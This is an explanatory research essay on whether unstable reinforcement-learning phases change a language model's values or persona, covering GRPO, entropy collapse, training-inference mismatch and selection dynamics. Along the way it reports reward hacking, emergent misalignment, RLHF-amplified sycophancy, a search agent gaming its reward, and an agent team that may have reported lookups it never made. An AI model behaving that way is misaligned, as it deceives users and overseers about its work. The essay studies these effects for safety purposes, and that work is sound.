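# Do unstable phases of reinforcement learning cause abrupt shifts in a model's values or persona?

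## What the question asks and what would answer it

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text. They then usually fine-tune it on example conversations, and many go on to use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Assistants get much of their skill at mathematics and coding, and some of their manner, from this last stage.

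During an unstable phase of reinforcement learning, the loss can jump, the outputs can turn repetitive, and the reward can fall within a few dozen steps and sometimes recover. Engineers mostly treat these episodes as a performance problem. Such an episode would also be a character problem if it could leave the model more flattering, for example, or willing to do harm in areas the training never covered.

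### One pass through the training loop

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, walks through a single step. The software draws a batch of prompts, for instance maths problems. The policy, which is the model under training seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, writes several complete attempts at each prompt. Each attempt is a rollout. A program scores every rollout, often with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the software then compares each score with the other scores for the same prompt:

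advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, so the two right answers get a positive advantage and the two wrong answers get a negative one. The weight update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, and a clip limits how much one batch can change any token's probability. The updated model then generates the next batch. Because it trains on its own output, a change in its behaviour alters the data for every later step.

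Many recipes also hold the policy near a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the objective, which up to a constant factor is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. At intervals the developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that step. Anyone who later wants to know what the model was like at step 200 needs a checkpoint from about then.

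### What "unstable" covers

A *loss spike* is a sharp rise in the training loss, the quantity the optimiser is designed to reduce. Spikes also occur in pretraining. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) lists spikes and interruptions in GPT-3's training, sharp surges in LLaMA's, and a divergence in PaLM's that forced engineers to return to an earlier checkpoint.

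*Entropy collapse* is a fall in policy entropy (how spread out the token probabilities are) so large that the model nearly stops sampling alternatives. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a common issue with algorithms like GRPO. In one of Verma's runs, which trained a model to answer questions by searching, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps without a crash, and the reward could still look fine.

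*Policy oscillation* means that training moves back and forth between policies instead of settling on one. The term comes from older reinforcement learning research. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that the policies in such a cycle are not guaranteed to be good, and *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) attributes oscillation mainly to aggressive updates combined with sampling errors.

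*Run collapse* is a rapid fall in reward or output quality, whether or not the run recovers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a reasoning model's run as collapsed when the average length of the reasoning drops below a set threshold (500 tokens on one maths benchmark) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. In a severe collapse during a GRPO run in *R³L* (2026), the size of the gradient (the signal that drives the weight update) passed 400 near step 190, and the KL divergence from the reference model exceeded 10 after step 200.

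A run can show one of these without the others, so a claim that "instability changed the model" needs to name the kind.

### What would count as a change of character

A model's *persona* is the character it presents by default, including its tone and stated attitudes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe the usual persona as a helpful Assistant identity that post-training cultivates. They use "persona drift" to mean slippage within a conversation, which differs from a change during training because the weights stay fixed.

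*Values* are the priorities that a model's choices show across situations, as far as tests can measure them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked each checkpoint 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, collected five answers per question, and had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They represented a model's value on a topic such as immigration by the averages of these three probabilities.

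*Sycophancy* usually means uncritical agreement. *SyPS* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic if it endorses or validates the user's belief without independently assessing it. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) argues that excessive praise is a separate problem that current methods cannot measure reliably. If this is right, a test for agreement could miss a surge in flattery.

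*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model that cheats on faulty coding tests might otherwise behave as before. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding.

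### Three hypotheses

If a training run becomes unstable and the resulting model has a different character, the instability may have caused the shift. A third factor, such as a flawed reward or a high learning rate (the size of each weight update), may have caused both. Or the two may be unrelated, and shifts may also occur in stable runs.

| Hypothesis | Timing | Runs that engineers stabilised | Runs that never became unstable |
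|---|---|---|---|
| Instability causes the shift | The shift begins during the unstable phase or soon after it | The shift shrinks or vanishes, even with the same reward and learning rate | Abrupt shifts are rare or absent |
| A third factor causes both | Both appear in the same runs, in either order | The shift survives unless the fix also removed the third factor | Shifts appear wherever the factor is strong enough to change behaviour but too weak to destabilise training |
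| The two are unrelated | Shifts fall anywhere in the run | Shifts are as common as before | Shifts are as common as in unstable runs |

An experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how easily a third factor could pass for the first hypothesis. They trained OLMo 3, an open model, on random rewards. With 10,000 mixed prompts, entropy spiked near step 400 and the scores for maths, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed at the same time. With 100 maths prompts, entropy fell slightly, yet the maths score still dropped from 86% to about 32%, while the other two held up fairly well. The meaningless reward did damage in both runs, and only one of them had an entropy spike. Someone who saw that run alone would probably have blamed the spike. (The experiment measured abilities, so it says nothing directly about values.)

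The learning rate is another possible third factor. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code fine-tuning of GPT-4o at 0.03 times the learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. That was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but large updates are also a standard cause of unstable runs. An engineer who stabilizes a run by lowering the learning rate, and then finds no shift in values, cannot tell whether the instability or the large updates were responsible, because the change removed both.

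Seeing instability before a change in values is weaker evidence of causation than it seems, because metrics respond at different speeds. In a set of failed runs, Verma found that the number of search steps per attempt became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. *LLMZero* (2026) reports a 16-fold spike in the KL term one or two training phases before validation scores got worse. If the metric for instability responds faster than the test of values, instability will seem to come first even if both have the same cause. Causation could also run the other way. A policy that has just discovered an exploit changes its outputs quickly, which may show up as a jump in KL.

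Repeated runs of one recipe make a better comparison, since chance alone can determine which of them collapse. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, the safest setting tested, which applied no length penalty to wrong answers, still collapsed midway through training when started from a different initialisation. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), which concerns learned simulators and not language models, reports that five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. If values changed only in the collapsed runs of such a set, that would considerably strengthen the first hypothesis, whereas a change in every run would suggest that the recipe was the cause.

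Two siblings would not be enough, though. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 coding runs and found that the step at which reward hacking took over varied between repeats of the same recipe, as well as with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of rollouts. The chance difference that made one sibling collapse might also have shifted its values independently of the collapse.

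The cleanest experiment would train two copies of one healthy checkpoint with the same reward, destabilise only one, and test the values of both before and after. It would then stabilise a third copy without changing the reward or learning rate. No published study appears to have done this, so the case for or against the first hypothesis has to be inferred from experiments with other aims.

### Changed values or broken output

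Collapsed runs often produce gibberish, or something close to it, which a careless test will score as misaligned even though the model has not adopted new goals. The usual safeguard is to have a second language model grade each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cut-off keeps nonsense out of the count, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds that the answer must also lie outside the domain of the training data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use a definition that requires a genuine change of behaviour and excludes loss of capability. They also train a control model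 on the same prompts with harmless answers, to separate the effect of the bad answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The coherence filter can raise the misalignment rate during an unstable phase even if the model gives no more misaligned answers than before, because the rate is a share of only the coherent answers. If 5 of 100 coherent answers are misaligned, the rate is 5%. If instability then turns 60 of the harmless answers into nonsense, the rate becomes 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. A rise in the rate therefore means little without the number of answers the filter removed.

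Response length can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in response length in the data. Reinforcement learning changes response length a lot. In the run that *LLMZero* describes, the average response grew from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens as the KL term spiked.

The two conditions are also sometimes hard to separate. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when answering questionnaires in character, and less consistent ratings when they answered the same question again in the same role. Betley and colleagues cite a dataset of incorrect human-written answers that produced broad misalignment, which correlated closely with incoherence. So a model can be both somewhat broken and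 somewhat changed. If the run recovers, testing a later checkpoint helps, because a new attitude that persists once the output is fluent again is hard to attribute to breakage.

### What makes a change abrupt

The first thing to establish is whether the shift is larger than the measurement noise. For a rate near 50%, Verma gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 36 test questions and 4.4 with 500. A difference between two checkpoints includes the error in both measurements, so with 500 independent questions at each, it needs to exceed roughly 6 points. Rare behaviours have narrower margins but also few cases to count. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions. It puts the noise floor of an unmodified model at about 1.4%, or one answer, and labels a checkpoint dangerous above 6%, which requires at least five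 answers. The 95% intervals around one answer in 72 and five in 72 overlap.

Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next for reasons unrelated to the sampling of answers. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses this variation to measure a benchmark's noise. For an unstable run, the natural baseline is the variation between checkpoints during a stable stretch of the same run. A jump several times larger than both this variation and the sampling noise deserves attention.

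Duration is harder to measure, because the gap between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can time a change. Bhatia and colleagues offer a usable measure called "drift time", the fraction of training that passes before a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual extreme. When they fine-tuned one Llama model on real chat logs, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09, so nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment in one model stay near zero until step 8 of about 40 and then rise sharply. That rules out a slow climb from the first step, but with only about eight checkpoints for the whole run, they couldn't distinguish a change that took one step from one that took four.

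Crossing a threshold doesn't make a change abrupt either. Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts cheat, and a steady climb would cross that mark at a single step, as a sudden jump would. Smooth growth can also look sudden for other reasons. Tying a shift to an unstable phase requires checkpoints that are closer together than the events in that phase. In the *R³L* example, about ten steps separated the gradient spike from the blow-up in KL. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the spike, the blow-up and any change in values could all fall between two checkpoints, which wouldn't show the order in which they happened.

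## What happens inside an unstable training run

Engineers have traced unstable runs to a loss of variety in the model's outputs, to numerical differences between the program that generates text and the program that trains on it, and to flaws in the reward. They tracked rewards, accuracy, entropy, gradients and response length through the unstable phase, but none of them tested the model's values, persona or safety before and after it. Their work therefore doesn't show whether instability changes a model's character, though their descriptions of the updates in a failing run give some idea of what those updates could do to a model.

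### How a policy stops exploring

At any point in a response, policy entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum runs over all of them. If four tokens are equally likely, H is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17 nats. In the second case, ten samples will all be the same token about 74% of the time.

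Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy. Successful attempts consist mostly of tokens that were already likely under the policy, and each update makes those tokens more likely. The next batch contains fewer alternatives, so the policy finds fewer new ways to succeed, and later updates reinforce an even narrower set. Eventually most attempts at a given problem are near copies of one another. They all pass or all fail, so every score equals the group's mean, GRPO gives each attempt an advantage of zero, and the group contributes no gradient.

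Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how often this happens. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.) If the policy solves a problem with probability p and makes g attempts, the chance that all the scores match is

p^g + (1 − p)^g

With eight attempts and a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are useless. The share rises to 50% at a success rate of 8.3% and to 85% at 2%. These figures assume that every problem is equally hard. If success rates vary around the same average, the share is higher.

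To see how a run gets into this state, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open coding model, on 5,000 solved problems and saved checkpoints after between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Before reinforcement learning, longer supervised training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 15.1% to 18.7%. The order reversed once reinforcement learning began, and the checkpoint with the least supervised training reached a pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) of 0.806, while the one with the most peaked at 0.481. In a second evaluation with more samples per problem, the gap at the end of training was much smaller, at 0.597 against 0.553.

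Between steps 10 and 400 of reinforcement learning, the deepest checkpoint's entropy fell 78%, from 0.018 to 0.004 nats, while the shallowest's fell 37%, from 0.078 to 0.049. This measure is narrow because it covers only the first token of the response and uses the lowest value among five test prompts. But the success rates are consistent with it, since by step 200 the deepest checkpoint solved only 2% of evaluation problems on a single attempt. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, trained with the same recipe, started reinforcement learning with success rates of 35% to 41%, far from the range where training is at risk, and improved slightly.

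Two attempts to rescue the collapsed checkpoint failed. A KL penalty made both the shallowest and the deepest checkpoint worse. Label smoothing trains the model to leave a little probability on every token in the vocabulary. It produced the best single-attempt success rate before reinforcement learning (60%) but then the worst peak pass@10 of any run (0.214). Extra entropy apparently doesn't help if it falls on useless tokens. Aphale and Liu acknowledge that a successful rescue would have been stronger evidence that entropy collapse causes the failure.

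A run in this state can do little to change a model's values, because most of its updates are close to zero. The risk to character would come earlier, while the model's output distribution is still narrowing. Suppose a model opens 60% of its answers with praise, and those answers score slightly better. Training could then push that share close to 100%. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Aphale and Liu measured only entropy and whether the code was correct.

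### Keeping entropy from collapsing or exploding

To prevent the collapse, Verma added a bonus for high entropy to the objective in two versions of a search agent (a model that answers questions by querying a search tool), but found no setting that worked for a whole run. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, and a large one caused an *entropy explosion*, in which probability spread over so many tokens that the text became incoherent. The pressure towards collapse changes during training, so a fixed bonus that balances it at step 50 can be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400.

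Verma next raised the upper limit of the clip, which lets rare tokens grow faster when they lead to success. This only delayed the collapse. A method called Clip-Cov did better. For each token it computes

(p − mean p) × (A − mean A)

where A is the advantage and the means are taken over the batch. Take a batch with a mean probability of 0.6 and a mean advantage of zero. A token with a probability of 0.95 and an advantage of 1 scores 0.35, while a rare token with a probability of 0.05 and the same advantage scores −0.55. High scores mark the tokens where training is making an already confident choice more confident. Clip-Cov blocks the update on a tiny share of them, 0.02% of tokens in Verma's run. Entropy then swung up and down by shrinking amounts around 0.73 nats and drifted to about 0.64 by step 750. Accuracy on two sets of simple questions rose by 5.6 and 8.4 points over the last 250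 of those steps, so a slow fall in entropy can be harmless or even useful. Verma judged the fix by entropy, accuracy and search behaviour.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

Most training systems generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and at limited precision the order affects the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, whereas adding the two 1s together first gives 258. These small differences accumulate into a training-inference mismatch, in which the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token.

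*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report from Meituan's LongCat team on a model for text, images and audio, describes an extreme mismatch between the generating program and the training program. While the team was training the model to understand images, a few tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the first program and as low as 0.01 in the second. For the other tokens in the same response, the difference averaged around 0.001.

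Suppose the policy reaches such a point 1,000 times. The generating program writes the odd token about 400 times, but the policy that the training program is updating would have written it about 10 times. The token therefore appears in the training data 40 times too often (0.4 / 0.01 = 40). If the attempts that contain it score above their group's average, the updates raise its probability 40 times too strongly. The usual clip doesn't correct this, because it uses the ratio of the training program's current probability to that same program's earlier probability, which is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 at the start of an update.

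The textbook correction is importance sampling, which multiplies the token's contribution by 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025, so 400 appearances count as 10. In the reverse case, where the generating program assigns a token a probability of 0.01 and the training program assigns it 0.4, the token gets a weight of 40, and a single such token can dominate a batch. Engineers therefore cap the large weights or discard the tokens that have them, which reintroduces some of the bias.

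In the LongCat runs, both of these versions delayed the failure by only a few steps. An odd token makes the rest of the response unreliable, so garbled text enters the training data. Updates then make garbled tokens more likely, which raises both the entropy and the mismatch in the next batch. Averaging the ratio over a response hides the problem. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 0.025 and the rest match, the geometric average is 0.996. The team's solution was to discard any response in which even one token's two probabilities differed by more than a set limit, along with any response whose entropy was far above the batch average. Rewards then rose steadily. The sections on reinforcement learning report rewards and task scores but no test of values or persona.

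This loop amplifies whichever tokens the rounding errors favour. Nothing in it selects for a coherent attitude, so it seems more likely to produce broken output than a new persona.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks process it. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the problem in a Baidu model with about a trillion parameters. The team first filtered out whole responses with too much mismatch, but this removed many low-entropy responses and destabilised the entropy early in training. (The report uses "entropy collapse" for both sharp rises and sharp falls in entropy.) Checking the mismatch token by token solved this. The team also reduced the weight of confident answers to questions that the model already answered reliably, to keep easy questions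 from narrowing the policy. The evidence for the token-level check is a set of training curves, which don't measure whether the model's character changed.

### A smaller learning rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that training itself partly causes the mismatch between the two programs. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on maths problems, the gradient and the mismatch grew together, and accuracy collapsed near step 300. Most forms of importance sampling delayed the collapse but made it worse. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small, even though the two programs still did the arithmetic differently. They hypothesise that large updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have bigger effects.

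Such a low rate also slows learning early on, when training is still stable. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign and found that response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They prove an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Each interval is 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump. The first cut came at step 204 for the 4B model and step 160 for an 8B model. Both runs stayed stable and reached a higher peak accuracy than runs at a constant rate. The comparison covers rewards, accuracy and optimiser metrics, but not the models' values.

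### The zero-mismatch experiment

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a cleaner intervention. The researchers wrote a generating program, VeXact, whose probabilities match those of the training program bit for bit. They trained the same model twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard generating program. Both runs used the same problems, reward and settings, so mismatch was the only intended difference.

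The first comparison used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses each batch for a single update. The vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

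A second comparison used GRPO and a 1.7B model. In one vLLM run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after about step 1665. With VeXact it stayed around 0.93. The researchers repeated the comparison with two more random seeds and with a Llama model, and VeXact remained stable each time. Estimates of KL divergence gave no early warning in the failing run, because they stayed close to those of the healthy run for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

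The researchers also checked whether updates moved each token's probability in the right direction, which is up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative. In the first ten steps of a run with mismatch, 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction, compared with none under VeXact. So mismatch can misdirect updates long before the run looks unstable.

Zhang and colleagues stabilised training by shrinking the updates, without removing the mismatch. VeXact also stabilised it, by removing the mismatch at an unchanged learning rate. Together, these results suggest that such collapses occur only when a mismatch is combined with large updates, but this is only a plausible reading because the two studies used different models and algorithms.

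The ideal experiment on whether instability changes a model's character would compare two otherwise identical runs, one of which becomes unstable. The VeXact runs come very close to this, but the study measured rewards and AIME scores, not values. If values were tested at the end of training, any difference could come from the stable run having learned much more mathematics rather than from the collapse. Comparing the runs just before and just after the collapse would reduce this problem.

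Other stabilising methods would be less useful for such a test, since most of them change something else that could affect values.

| Method | What it changes | Problem for a test of values |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | The size of every update | Values may shift less simply because everything does |
| KL penalty | The distance from the reference model | It holds the model's character in place directly |
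| Filtering responses | The training data | The discarded responses may differ in style or content |
| Clip-Cov | Which confident tokens can grow | It may stop a common manner from becoming universal |
| Matched programs | Numerical agreement | The stable run learns more, so the two runs diverge in ability |

### Policy oscillation

Policy oscillation arises in older reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of each action and then switch to the action with the highest estimate. For example, a delivery robot might use route A and have little recent data about route B. If its estimate for B is slightly too high, it switches to B. Driving on B corrects that estimate, but the two estimates share parameters, so the estimate for A drifts too high and the robot switches back. This can happen even if both routes are bad. Later methods limited how far one update could move the policy,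 and the clip in GRPO is based on that idea. GRPO also shifts probabilities gradually instead of jumping to the action that looks best, which should make this cycle less likely.

To show that a language model's behaviour oscillates, someone would have to find a behaviour at one checkpoint, see it missing at a later one, and find it again after that. A reward curve that falls and recovers, as in the GRPO run with vLLM, doesn't show this, and neither does the entropy that swung back and forth in Verma's Clip-Cov run. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on cheating come closer because they include collapse followed by relearning. If a persona did oscillate, the result of a test would depend on which checkpoint the tester picked.

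### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

An earlier run of Verma's search agent failed differently, and the agent's behaviour seems to have changed well before the collapse. The reward combined a correctness score, based on word overlap with the right answer, a bonus for answers that drew on the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Every part counted whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could raise its reward through the other four parts without becoming more accurate. At step 500, its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged 26.8%. By step 1000, the reward had risen to about 0.50 and accuracy had fallen to 19.9%.

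Verma's step numbers don't quite agree. In a table, Verma lists the collapse at step 1302, when the responses grew until they reached the length limit. In the text, Verma writes that the reward was still rising at step 1302 and that reward and accuracy diverged there. They must have diverged earlier, since accuracy was already down by about seven points at step 1000. The table also includes a second collapse at step 1416, after Verma had doubled the length limit, which suggests that the limit was not the cause. Most likely, accuracy began to fall between steps 500 and 1000 and the run collapsed around step 1300. Even the fall in accuracy is a little uncertain, because early evaluations in this project used about 36 questions per dataset. If these averages come from those evaluations, a seven-point gap is within the margin of error.

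Verma blames the form of the reward. The corrected version multiplies the four behavioural parts by

F1 × sigmoid(F1)

where F1 is the correctness score. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one, so good behaviour no longer pays unless the answer is at least partly right. Verma reports that the exploit then disappeared. But in a separate test without this factor, the agent got worse and did not collapse. The flawed reward may therefore have been enough to produce the bad habits, while the collapse needed something more.

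On that reading, a third factor explains the case better than instability does, because the behaviour changed while the run still looked healthy. But this is one run, and the measurements cover only accuracy, the use of retrieved text and the number of searches, so they don't show whether the agent's attitudes changed outside its search task.

An alarm based on the reward would have missed the first stage, because Verma's reward was still high at step 1000, when accuracy had already dropped. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which also concerns search agents, dates a collapse from the reward, which must first reach 98% of its peak and then stay below 80% of that peak for five consecutive steps. This definition would miss that stage too. It also relies on the run's highest reward, which is unknown until the run ends, so it suits later analysis better than live monitoring.

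*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports a much sharper change. One of its experiments used reinforcement learning with an outcome-based reward to train the searching agent in a team of agents. The researchers tested it on the same 1,000 questions every 100 steps.

| Measure | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows with no search | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
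| Workflows with a final answer | 64.8% | 78.8% | 49.9% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Exact match | 27.0% | 30.9% | 26.0% | 21.8% | 19.2% |

Almost every workflow included a search at step 300, and none did at step 400. The switch could have taken anywhere from one step to nearly a hundred. Only half the workflows produced an answer at step 300, which may have been an early sign of trouble, but one low reading is weak evidence. Broken output does not explain the change. The system never searched in 20,000 later test workflows, yet 99.5% of them still contained subtasks and reports. If those reports implied that an agent had looked something up, the system also became less honest. The published figures count searches, finished answers and correct answers, so they don't show whether the reports implied this.

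## Why steady training can produce sudden changes in behaviour

Within 100 training steps, the agents in *MultiAgent-OPD* went from searching in almost every workflow to never searching. Training that slightly favours one behaviour over another, by the same amount at every step, can cause a switch this sudden without anything having broken.

### A constant push

Suppose a model can respond to a kind of prompt in two ways, and the second earns more reward. Let p be the share of rollouts that show the second behaviour. In the simplest selection model, every step multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by the same factor. The log-odds therefore rise by a fixed amount s per step:

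ln(p / (1 − p)) after t steps = ln(p / (1 − p)) at the start + s × t

With s = 0.1, the odds grow by about 10.5% per step. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% (log-odds of −6.91) takes 47 steps to reach 10% (log-odds of −2.20) and another 44 to reach 90%.

| Step | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12.9% | 64.4% | 95.7% |

Someone comparing checkpoints from steps 0 and 100 would see the behaviour go from one rollout in a thousand to nearly all of them. Checkpoints every 25 steps would still show a jump of more than 50 percentage points between steps 50 and 75. Yet training pushed the model towards the behaviour equally strongly at every step, and the run was never unstable.

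The early part of the rise is easy to miss. A test with 500 answers would contain the behaviour about six times at step 25, and most likely once or not at all at step 0. With several thousand answers per checkpoint, an evaluator could plot the log-odds instead of the share. Steady selection would then give a straight line, and a spike that really changed the model should show up as a step or a bend. (A change in the training data or the reward would bend the line too.)

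### When the push is not constant

The fixed rise in log-odds comes from replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a type spreads in proportion to how common it already is and how far it beats the average:

change in p = η × p × (reward − average reward)

where η is the learning rate. With two behaviours and small steps, the log-odds rise by η times the difference in reward. A training method called natural gradient produces the same dynamics in a very simple policy, one that stores a single adjustable number (a logit) for each behaviour. It measures the size of an update by how far the probabilities move, whereas an ordinary gradient measures how far the logits move.

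Most training uses ordinary policy gradients. Geodesic, a research group that studies what a model brings into reinforcement learning, derives their effect on the same simple policy. Each logit changes by

η × p × advantage

where the advantage is again the reward minus the average. The extra p is there because training can only reinforce a behaviour when the model samples it. For two behaviours, the log-odds now rise by 2η × p × (1 − p) × the difference in reward, which is tiny at 0.1% and largest at 50%. Adding up the steps, the wait from 0.1% to 10% takes about 38 times as long as the climb from 10% to 90%. If the climb takes 44 steps, as before, the wait takes about 1,650. So the change looks even more sudden under ordinary gradients than under the constant push.

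GRPO gives rare successes more weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With very large groups, this would shorten the wait to about five times the length of the climb. But if a behaviour appears in 0.1% of attempts and each group has eight attempts, only about one group in 125 will contain it.

A language model doesn't store a separate number for each behaviour, so an update on one response also changes others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how the probability of a single attempt changes in that case. The change is again the learning rate times the attempt's current probability times a growth rate, plus noise, and the paper calls the result "replicator-like". However, the growth rate is a sum over attempts at all the training prompts, each weighted by its probability, its advantage and a coupling term that links it to the attempt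 in question. The rate therefore changes as the policy changes, and a rare behaviour could become more likely because it resembles a common one that is rewarded.

The figures of 47 and 44 steps illustrate the shape and are not predictions for a real run. Deng and colleagues recorded the spread of cheating in real runs and fitted dynamics to it, and those runs are a better guide to actual speeds.

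### How a small change of setting can flip the outcome

A KL penalty limits how far selection can go. If training continues until the penalty balances the reward, the policy settles at

probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a behaviour has odds of 1 to 1,000 in the reference model and earns 1 point more reward than the alternative. At β = 0.2, its odds grow by a factor of e^5, about 148, and its share reaches about 13%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and the share reaches about 96%. The two behaviours are equally common when β is about 0.145.

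These shares match those in the table at steps 50 and 100. Each step of the selection model adds 0.1 to the log-odds, while the penalised optimum adds the reward difference divided by β, so 50 steps shift the log-odds as much as a β of 0.2 does, and 100 steps as much as a β of 0.1.

An engineer who halves β between two runs, or doubles the scale of the reward, could therefore get a model with a different dominant behaviour even though both runs went smoothly. If β stays fixed during a run, the formula predicts an abrupt change between runs with different settings, but not when a change would happen within a run. Real runs also only approximate the optimum the formula describes.

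### How preference data amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this formula to models that endorse a user's false belief. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. They prove that optimising against such a reward changes the rate of agreement by

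Cov(agreement, exp(reward / β)) / mean of exp(reward / β)

where the covariance and the mean run over the reference model's own answers. (Their β is the reciprocal of this one.) Agreement grows exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry the large exponential weights. When the penalty is strong, so that the policy can't move far, the condition becomes simpler, and agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

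As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring answers count for more and the average for less, so a behaviour that training was making rarer can become more common instead. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3 because they are especially charming, so agreement averages only 0.03. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 42%. At β = 0.5 it is 65%, and at β = 0.33 it is about 95%.

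Under replicator dynamics, further training has the same effect as a lower β. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall at the first checkpoints, conclude that training was helping, and then see it surge, even though the reward had not changed and training had not become unstable. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in sycophancy can switch sign, but the extension to successive checkpoints is an inference from the selection model.

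Agreement gets a higher reward because the people who compared the answers preferred it. Suppose that, when one answer agrees with a false belief and the other doesn't, raters prefer the one that agrees 60% of the time. The standard way of training a reward model turns odds of 60 to 40 into a reward difference of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the reference model agrees with false beliefs 5% of the time, optimisation raises this to 29% at β = 0.2 and to 75% at β = 0.1, so a mild preference among raters can become the model's usual behaviour.

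A few strong preferences for correction can outweigh a majority for agreement, though, because the outcome depends on the average of the log-odds across pairs. If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but favour correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and sycophancy would fall under a strong penalty.

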